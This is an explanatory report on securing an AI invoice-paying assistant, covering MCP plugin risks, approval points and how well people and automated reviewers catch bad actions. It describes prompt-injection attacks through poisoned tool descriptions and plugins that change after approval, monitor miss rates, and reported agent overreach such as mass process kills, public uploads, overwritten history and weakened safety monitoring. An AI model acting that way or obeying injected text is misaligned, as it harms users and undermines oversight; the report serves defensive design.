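Plugins usually connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A software company can write one MCP plugin for its invoice database, and any agent that supports the standard can use it. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. According to the maintainers' announcement of that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The maintainers now plan two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*), so companies will need to recheck the standard's requirements regularly.

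### Host, client and server

In MCP's terminology, a plugin is a "server", even when it runs on the clerk's own computer.

| Part | What it does | In the accounts assistant | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Keeps the conversation, works with the model, applies security policy and asks for consent | The orchestrator and the clerk's screen | Everything its clients hold |
| Client | Connects the host to exactly one server | One for each plugin | The access token for that server |
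| Server | Offers tools and runs them | The email, invoice, supplier and payment plugins | Its own login to the mailbox, database or bank |

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host passes each server only the information it needs.

The clients run inside the host's process, so anyone who takes over the host gets all the clients' tokens. MCP also leaves the host to enforce security policy, whereas the four-zone design treats the orchestrator as untrusted and keeps the policy gate separate. A company that wants this separation can put its gate between the clients and the servers. Since July, every request sent over the web must carry the tool's name in a header, where a gate can read it without opening the message. The gate can block the payment tool by name, but to judge a single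 payment it also needs the account number and the amount.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a remote server uses it, the client obtains a token for that server alone. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not pass the client's token to another system. The payment server therefore needs its own login to the bank, which prevents one way a confused deputy can arise. Servers on the host's machine usually take their credentials from settings supplied when they start.

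These rules stop a token from working in the wrong place, but they don't keep its permissions narrow. If a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks for every permission the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes listing all possible permissions as a common mistake.

### Tool descriptions as untrusted input

A tool's definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the arguments. The host puts the definition in the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. Whoever writes the description can therefore add text to the prompt for every task, even if the model never calls the tool, whereas an attacker's email reaches the model only if the agent opens it.

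Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario close to the accounts assistant. A finance team builds an agent for supplier invoices and connects it to the approved supplier list, to Outlook and to an outside company's plugin that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the plugin without a separate security review. A later update to the plugin poisons the tool's description. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that the agent treats the description as a legitimate instruction and sends out sensitive information through a tool call that looks normal.

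This attack also gets around some of the strongest defences against prompt injection. CaMeL's planning model never sees the emails, but it needs the tool descriptions to write a plan. If an attacker has written one of those descriptions, the plan can be wrong from the start.

### When a plugin changes after approval

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a paper by the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp plugin and to a malicious one. The malicious plugin showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. Isolating the plugins' servers from each other did not prevent this, because the same agent read both plugins' descriptions.

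Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, lets a server change its list of tools. It recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, and a dishonest server could withhold the notice. It also does not require the host to seek approval again after a change. The NSA found that servers an agent already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without fresh approval, and that users often don't know this has happened.

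Approval of a tool should cover one exact definition, just as a manager's approval covers one exact payment. When someone approves a tool, the host can store a digest of its name, description, argument format and other fields, then recompute the digest each time it fetches the tool list. If the digest has changed, the host should keep the tool out of the prompt until someone has reviewed the change.

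Microsoft's *MCP03* recommends a review after any change to a tool's description or behaviour. Changes in behaviour are harder to detect. A digest can cover a plugin's code as well as its definition if the plugin runs on the company's own computers. But if it runs on the supplier's, the supplier can replace the code without changing the definition, and the digest will still match.

### Read-only and destructive hints

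A definition may also contain annotations, which are short statements about what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol maintainers reviewed them in a post in March 2026. Four of them answer yes-or-no questions:

| Annotation | Question | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
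| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

By default, the host should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Many servers provide no annotations, and some clients don't apply these defaults consistently.

An annotation cannot enforce anything because it is separate from the tool's code. A plugin can mark its tool as read-only and delete files anyway. When developers first proposed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use untrusted information. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. That requirement remains in the July specification.

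Hints from a plugin the company wrote itself can still be useful. A host might skip confirmation for a tool marked read-only and show a warning before running one marked destructive. For an outside plugin, the company's staff should decide which tools are safe. Xu and colleagues' tests showed that a wrong read-only label can undo the policy gate's protection.

The hint about repeating calls matters especially in the accounts assistant, because a repeated call could pay an invoice twice. If the connection breaks before a result arrives, the July version requires the client to send the request again under a new number, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The payment tool can't use that number to recognize a repeated payment, so it still needs a reference that stays the same across attempts, such as the invoice number.

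Developers have proposed more annotations, including a set from GitHub and OpenAI that would describe how sensitive or trustworthy data is. The Model Context Protocol project lists this proposal as a draft. Such labels could help a host track data as it moves between tools, but a malicious plugin could supply false labels too.

### Risk belongs to the combination

Judging the risk of a tool that searches email requires knowing what else the agent can do. If the agent can only show results to the clerk, a planted instruction may mislead her but cannot make the agent send anything out. If the agent also has a tool that contacts outside addresses, the same search can supply data that the agent then sends to an attacker. The maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

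Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three properties that together make data theft possible:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. It takes in untrusted content.
3. It can send data out.

Researchers have demonstrated the danger by planting instructions in a calendar event and combining an MCP calendar plugin with a separate tool that runs code. A single plugin can also supply all three properties. The NSA cites the GitHub plugin, which could access all of a user's private and public repositories at once. A malicious or compromised tool could read from a private repository and publish the contents in a public one.

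Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The two tests give different answers for some versions of the accounts assistant:

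| Version of the assistant | Willison's properties | Meta's properties |
|---|---|---|
| Reads supplier email and payroll, sends email, makes payments | 3 | 3 |
| The same, but with no way to send data out | 2 | 3 |
| Pays from purchase orders written by staff and reads nothing from outside | At most 2 | 2 |

The second version requires removing the email-sending tool and having fixed code write each payment's reference. The payee can read the reference, so if the agent wrote it, a planted instruction could lead the agent to put an employee's salary there.

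Even then, the Hartley Print fraud would work in the second version, because it doesn't require private data to leave the company. Willison's test is about data theft, so it doesn't cover this fraud. Meta's rule covers it because changing a supplier record and making a payment both count towards the rule's third property.

The third version passes both tests but can still lose money. The assistant may pay Hartley Printing Supplies instead of Hartley Print, or pay the same purchase order twice. Meta's rule defends against prompt injection but does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. Both tests also seem to miss the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. The model was reading strangers' web pages and could submit forms, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it had access to private data.

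A company can also pass the tests by splitting a dangerous task between sessions. For example, one session might copy invoices from email into a spreadsheet on Monday, with no access to the bank or other private data. On Friday, another session, which cannot read email, pays everything in the spreadsheet. Each session appears to have only two of Meta's properties, but a fake invoice still gets paid. To apply either test correctly, the company has to count the spreadsheet as untrusted content, because strangers wrote the invoices.

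### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

Even well-chosen plugins depend on the framework that connects them to the model. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws, both since fixed, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Either flaw could let an attacker use prompt injection to take control of the computer running the agent.

One flaw was in a search feature of the Python version. The framework inserted a value chosen by the model into code and then ran that code. It tried to reject dangerous code by looking for forbidden terms, but Microsoft's researchers got past this check. The repaired version allows only a short list of operations.

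The other was in the .NET version, where a developer had accidentally included a file-transfer function among the tools the model could call. The function ran outside the sandbox and could save a file anywhere on the host machine. Microsoft removed it from the model's tools and restricted where it could save files.

Microsoft attributes both flaws to the design of the framework and its tools, not to the model, which was turning language into tool calls as intended. Neither fix changed the model, which supports this view. A model that resisted the planted text would have prevented the attack in a particular case, but the next model might not resist it. Microsoft advises treating any argument the model can influence as though an attacker had written it.

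The flaws also show the limits of reviewing a plugin's definition. A careful reviewer could have spotted an unexpected file tool in the list, but would not have suspected the search feature. Microsoft's demonstration used a hotel lookup tool, which any honest developer would have marked as read-only.

### The NSA's recommendations

The NSA considers MCP's security "uneven" and dependent on how carefully each developer implements it. Many of its recommendations apply familiar security practice to plugins:

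- Choose plugins that someone still maintains, and review their code.
- Put agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, and keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data.
- Run servers locally when they handle private data, and send outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses.
- Check every argument against its expected format, range and context.
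- Run each tool in a sandbox with the fewest permissions it needs.
- Sign messages, and give them expiry times and protection against reuse.
- Treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step.
- Log each call with its exact arguments and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of plugins with their versions and known flaws, and scan the network for servers that nobody authorised.

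Limiting what a tool can reach is the most dependable part of this advice, because it works even if the model follows a planted instruction. Signatures have a narrower use, as the forged approvals in Safin and colleagues' tests showed. The NSA also suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, the kind of filter that David C warns against.

The NSA paper refers to the November 2025 MCP specification. The July version removes the protocol's built-in sessions, so an attacker can no longer hijack one by stealing its identifier. It also tightens the checks that clients make when they obtain tokens. But authorization is still optional, and giving a person the ability to refuse tool calls is still only a recommendation.

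### Rules for admitting a plugin

A company can turn this advice into a short set of rules for its accounts assistant:

1. Approve one fixed version of the plugin. Store digests of its code and definitions, and turn the plugin off if either changes without review. Security fixes need a quick review, or the company will keep running versions with known flaws.
2. Run the plugin in a separate process, inside a sandbox. *Security Best Practices* warns that a local plugin otherwise has the same privileges as the program that starts it. The invoice plugin should be able to contact the invoice database and nothing else.
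3. Give the plugin its own credentials, limited to what its tools need. The Agentic AI Foundation also recommends separating the routes for reading and writing. One plugin could look up supplier records with a read-only login, and another could hold the login that changes them.
4. Let the company's staff, not the plugin's developer, record which tools read, change or delete data. The record should identify each tool by its server's address as well as its name, because two plugins can both offer a tool called "pay_invoice".
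5. Before adding a plugin, apply Willison's and Meta's tests to everything the agent will then be able to do in a session.

A company cannot fully apply the rule about fixed versions to a plugin that runs on another company's computers. The accounts assistant can still limit what such a plugin receives and how it influences the model. A remote service that checks bank details needs the supplier's name and account number, but not the email they came from. The host can also give the model a description of the service written by the company's staff instead of the service's own. The service's answer remains untrusted, so a reply that an account is genuine should not be enough to change the supplier record.

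## Which actions need a human decision

Even with restricted plugins, the accounts assistant could still take many actions alone. An approval point is a place in the workflow where an action waits for a decision by someone or something other than the agent, such as a policy gate, an automated reviewer or a person. A consequential action is one whose effects reach outside the agent's workspace or are hard to undo, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file.

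Many consequential actions don't need a human decision. Ordinary code can check that a £60 phone bill matches the contract. Other actions don't need one because the system should always refuse them. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude Code's automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

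An agent should not decide which of its own actions need human approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five other national agencies, leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators. An agent that asks for approval only when it thinks an action is risky won't ask when it has underestimated the risk, which is when asking would help most.

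### Six criteria

Reversibility is the most common criterion. Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10, giving 0 to fully reversible ones such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), the security specialist Lenny Zeltser also considers how damaging a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. In his summary for SANS, a security training organisation, he adds that an agent should act alone only if people can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads. For example, having a backup doesn't make it safe to delete the supplier records if restoring them takes two days and payments are due tomorrow.

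An action can affect many more people and systems than the user realises. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands. The accounts assistant could likewise affect every supplier by changing the default payment terms instead of one supplier's terms.

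Disclosure to outsiders is hard to reverse because nobody can make a recipient forget. It can happen through a file upload or a link as well as a message. In another internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's default rules also block posting a link to a public data-sharing service if the web address contains the shared content, unless the user named that service.

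Spending and legal commitments need their own rules. Zeltser treats spending as a separate kind of action because an agent can use up a budget before anyone notices. Rules for coding agents are a poor model for them. The four groups of block rules that Anthropic describes don't include spending, presumably because coding agents seldom make payments. Legal commitments are easier to miss, since an agent can accept a supplier's new terms in one short email that costs nothing that day but may bind the company for a year.

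Changes to permissions or monitoring make later harm easier to cause or harder to detect, even if they do no immediate harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

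Finally, an agent may be unsure what the user authorised. Anthropic tells its reviewer to check whether the user authorised an action, which is stricter than checking whether the action relates to the user's goal. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user confirms it. Even a clear permission can be too general. For example, force-pushing overwrites the history of a shared copy of code, and under Anthropic's current rules, "you can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

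### Hard cases

Version control software keeps earlier versions of files, so deleting a file from a version-controlled folder should be easy to undo. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files freely in such folders but only read files in others.

The distinction is sensible but rough, because version control can restore only versions that were committed, or saved to the history. An uncommitted file is no safer than one in an ordinary folder. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work runs, Claude Code checks for such work and tells the reviewer whether there is any. The history also needs protection, because a file deleted along with its history can't be restored from it. Codex therefore makes the history folder read-only by default.

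Pushing code means sending commits to another copy of the project, usually on a hosting service. Codex asks before pushing to a private or public repository because both require network access. Claude Code lets the agent push to the repository it is working in, but checks what the push contains and where it is going. Anthropic notes that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on the destination. A team's internal code may go to its private repository but not to a public one, and Anthropic's rules don't allow passwords in either.

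When checking the destination of a push, the reviewer can mistake a public repository for a private one, because by default it treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something in the conversation, indicate otherwise. It therefore helps for a company to list its public repositories in the settings. A user can also require a person's approval for every push, but a rule that matches commands beginning with "git push" misses the command when an option comes between the two words.

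Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode listed pushing directly to a project's main branch as a blocked action, but the current rules allow it. The hosting service can still refuse such a push if the project's owners have protected the branch. Asking the user as well adds little when another system already has a reliable check.

A limit on each supplier's running total catches a large payment split into small ones, but not many small payments to different suppliers. If a fraudster created ten false suppliers and billed £900 from each, only a total across all suppliers would reveal the £9,000 loss. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining fixed facts about an action, such as its type, with changing ones, such as how often similar requests arrive. The final classification should follow fixed rules, with a model's output as at most an optional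 input. When a payment crosses the limit, the manager should see all the payments that led up to it, because the last one may look harmless on its own.

The last case comes from Anthropic's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Colleagues may also have been using some of the branches.

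To remedy this, the agent could list the branches it proposes to delete, with the author and date of the last change to each, and ask the user to confirm. An accounts assistant told to "tidy up the supplier list" should likewise list its proposed changes and ask first. Otherwise it might merge Hartley Print and Hartley Printing Supplies as duplicates and send one company's money to the other.

### Five published schemes

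The following schemes all require a decision before some actions, but they select those actions differently.

| Scheme | What needs a decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode | Actions not already covered by simple rules, which the reviewer compares with more than twenty block rules | An automated reviewer, then a person after repeated blocks |
| OpenAI, Codex | Leaving the sandbox, using the network, some tool calls with side effects | The user, or an automated reviewer if she turns it on |
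| AWS | Every write, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages | One or more people, chosen by fixed rules |
| Zeltser | Whatever the company decides for each kind of action | A named person answers for each workflow |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Actions with high impact or a high cost of error | Several agents for moderate stakes, and a person as well for high stakes |

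Anthropic's block rules cover four groups of actions: destroying data or sending it out; weakening security, for instance by turning off logging; acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an outside project; and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. These groups match most of the six criteria, but applying them requires a model's judgment. The user's explicit instruction can override the rules Anthropic calls soft denials, but not the hard ones.

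Codex's main rule is easier to enforce because the operating system can detect when a command tries to leave the sandbox. But whether a command leaves the sandbox is only a rough guide to whether it is harmful. An agent can overwrite the only copy of a file inside the workspace without asking, yet it has to ask before downloading a harmless public document. Codex also always asks before calling a tool whose developer has labelled it destructive, although such labels are only hints.

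AWS requires approval from one person even for low-risk writes, which in the accounts assistant would include correcting a typo in an invoice note. AWS also warns that people start approving without looking when every action is sent to them, so a company may want to exempt writes that are easy to reverse.

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. The company gives each class one of five levels of autonomy:

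| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
| Supervised | Carries out an action after approval | Approves each action |
| Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| Independent | Acts alone | Audits the results |

The biggest step is from supervised to conditional autonomy, because the agent can then act before anyone has reviewed the action. Under the matrix, each grant of autonomy expires on a set date, and events such as two wrongly removed messages in a quarter can end it early. Zeltser also considers a significant change to the agent's model a reason to revisit the decision, since it was based on how the agent performed with the old model.

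The national agencies' guidance, which the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most cautious of the five. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that pays invoices. They also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this gives little protection if the agents all rely on the same facts.

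### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
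- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The article specifically requires human approval only for actions based on systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

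The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

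Paying suppliers is not among the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, so Article 14 would not normally cover the accounts assistant. That could change if the company also used the assistant to assess individual customers' creditworthiness or evaluate employees' performance, which are both listed.

### Forms of approval

Individual approval suits rare and serious actions, such as a £40,000 payment. The approval should cover the exact payment, which a digest ensures. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. However, a persuasive explanation could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from its automated reviewer for this reason, and a manager could be persuaded in the same way. The approval screen should therefore show the manager the supplier record and the purchase order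 before the assistant's explanation.

A standing approval lets an agent take similar actions without asking again. Codex users, for example, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). Standing approvals tend to be too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or pattern of values, and making it easy to withdraw. Approval to pay this month's £85 cleaning bill from the usual supplier is narrow enough, unlike a general approval to pay suppliers.

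When a person approves a whole plan, one decision covers many steps. Claude Code can investigate a task and write a plan before it edits anything. The user can then let the edits run under auto mode, approve each one herself, or send the plan back. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or they may find more to disagree with in a plan, such as the choice of method. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent has yet to discover. If the clerk approves a plan to pay every invoice due on Friday, she may not know how many there are or which accounts they name.

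Batch approval comes later, when the details are known. The clerk sees a list of the payments, each with its payee, amount and account number, and can remove any she doubts. One false invoice is easy to overlook among forty, so the screen can put unusual entries at the top, such as a first payment to a supplier or an amount twice the normal size.

Approval by two people suits the few actions that could cause a large loss. It adds little if the second person sees only the same screen and the first person's approval. To check a change to a supplier's bank details, one employee could phone the supplier on a number the company already had, and another could compare the supplier's answer with the proposed change.

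The last form is a delay during which people can cancel the action. For example, the assistant schedules a payment for 4 p.m., and anyone in the accounts department can cancel it before then. If nobody responds, the payment goes out, whereas ordinary approval would block it. A company should therefore use a delay only for payments it would be willing to make even if nobody reviewed them.

### Making an action reversible

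Changing how an action works can remove the need for human approval. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. If it deletes messages permanently, a person should approve each deletion, because one mistake could destroy a genuine message. If it moves them to a quarantine instead, an administrator can restore any message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

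The accounts assistant can use the same method by archiving emails instead of deleting them and saving replies as drafts. When a supplier sends new bank details, the assistant can store them as a pending change that the executor ignores until employees confirm it. The assistant can then finish the paperwork without interrupting anyone, and the company needs a human decision only for the step that could redirect money.

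The agent has to be unable to remove the means of undoing its actions. If the assistant can empty the archive, it could make every earlier deletion permanent while trying to free up space. Somebody also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. A quarantine that keeps messages for 30 days doesn't help an employee who first looks for a missing contract after six weeks.

Some actions can't be made reversible. Asking a stranger to delete an email doesn't guarantee that he will, and a payment may be impossible to recover once the bank has sent it. The company can still delay such actions, but it can't undo them afterward if it made the wrong decision.

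### A decision table for the accounts assistant

The table applies the criteria to the assistant's main actions. The sums are examples, and a company would set its own according to what it could afford to lose. If an action fits more than one row, the strictest applies. The policy gate uses the typed request and the company's records to select the row, so the model cannot select a less strict one.

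| Action | Main reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, invoices and supplier records | Changes nothing and sends nothing out | Allow |
| Archive an email or save a draft reply | Staff can undo it | Allow |
| Send a standard payment notice to the address in the supplier record | Fixed content and a known recipient | Allow and log |
| Send any other email outside the company | Nobody can take it back | The clerk approves the text and recipient |
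| Pay up to £500 to the account on record, with a matching purchase order and no more than £5,000 a week in total | The possible loss is small and capped | Schedule for 4 p.m., with a chance to cancel |
| Make other matching payments of up to £10,000 to the account on record | The sums are larger | The clerk approves a daily batch |
| Pay more than £10,000, or pay without a matching purchase order | A large loss, or no independent evidence of the debt | A manager approves the exact payment |
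| Accept new contract terms or place an order | Commits the company | A manager approves the exact terms |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | Could redirect every later payment | Save as pending, then one employee phones the supplier and another approves |
| Merge or delete supplier records after a vague request | The clerk may have meant something else | List the exact records and ask her |
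| Change the assistant's own limits, permissions or logs | Weakens the other checks | Refuse, and leave any change to an administrator |
| Send payroll data to a supplier | No task of the assistant's requires it | Refuse |

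## How well people and automated reviewers catch bad actions

Several rows of the accounts assistant's decision table depend on a clerk or manager noticing that something is wrong. They are less likely to notice if they have to approve many actions, most of them harmless, because they scrutinize each one less. This is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider it a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

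An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own. Any reviewer, human or automated, can be measured by its miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate, which is the share of harmless actions it stops.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful person would approve most of them. The same users reject 39% of plans, so they do sometimes object, but neither figure measures how many dangerous commands they approve. Measuring that requires showing people commands that are known to be dangerous.

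### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Claude Code's auto mode judged the same commands.

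People blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89.0%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either a person or auto mode objected to would have caught 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), of which both caught 137, only auto mode caught 800, and only people caught 6. Adding a person to every decision would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone. If people and auto mode had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, so they seem to have caught mainly the dangers that auto mode also caught.

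The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The main objection to the study is that the testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted what they were working on. A developer has more reason to read prompts about her own project and knows which commands are unusual for it. But she may also have approved thousands of similar prompts over several months, which could make her less careful than a tester. The figure for developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

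Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. The commands tested were clearly dangerous, so auto mode's 89% may not hold for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real work from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. Its safety systems flagged some sessions, and a model graded each of these for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious actions were those that scored at least 7 on Anthropic's ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

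These users were working on their own projects, which answers part of the objection to the tester study. But they chose which mode to use, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or written clearer requests. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

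### Independent studies of human approval

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

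Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while the testers had to interpret commands. Bad requests were also common in Yan's study, so participants had reason to stay alert, and the session took about 11 minutes. The actions were milder too. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might have welcomed, but 12 of the 34 people in this group also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

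In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. Showing people fewer requests did not make them noticeably more careful, but 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to set in.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices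 involving agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because they used agents more, although the difference remained after adjusting for use. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but they often missed those that produced no visible failure, while feeling sure of their judgment. A payment to a fraudster's account also produces no visible failure, because the bank reports success.

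### How auto mode reviews an action

According to Anthropic, auto mode does not review tools that only read data. It also skips review for edits to files inside the project, because people can inspect and undo them with version control. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, to the reviewer model.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it decides to block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is used only when there is some sign of danger.

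Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It is also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

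In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't see Claude's explanations or the output of tools. When Anthropic tried adding both, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when the user's messages were hidden too, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Without tool output, though, the reviewer can't always check where Claude got its information. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found the job's number in a search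 or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the reviewer with invented cases. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended to new attacks.

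Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully.

### How Auto-review works in Codex

Codex has to ask before it goes beyond its sandbox. With OpenAI's Auto-review turned on, a separate agent answers in place of the user.

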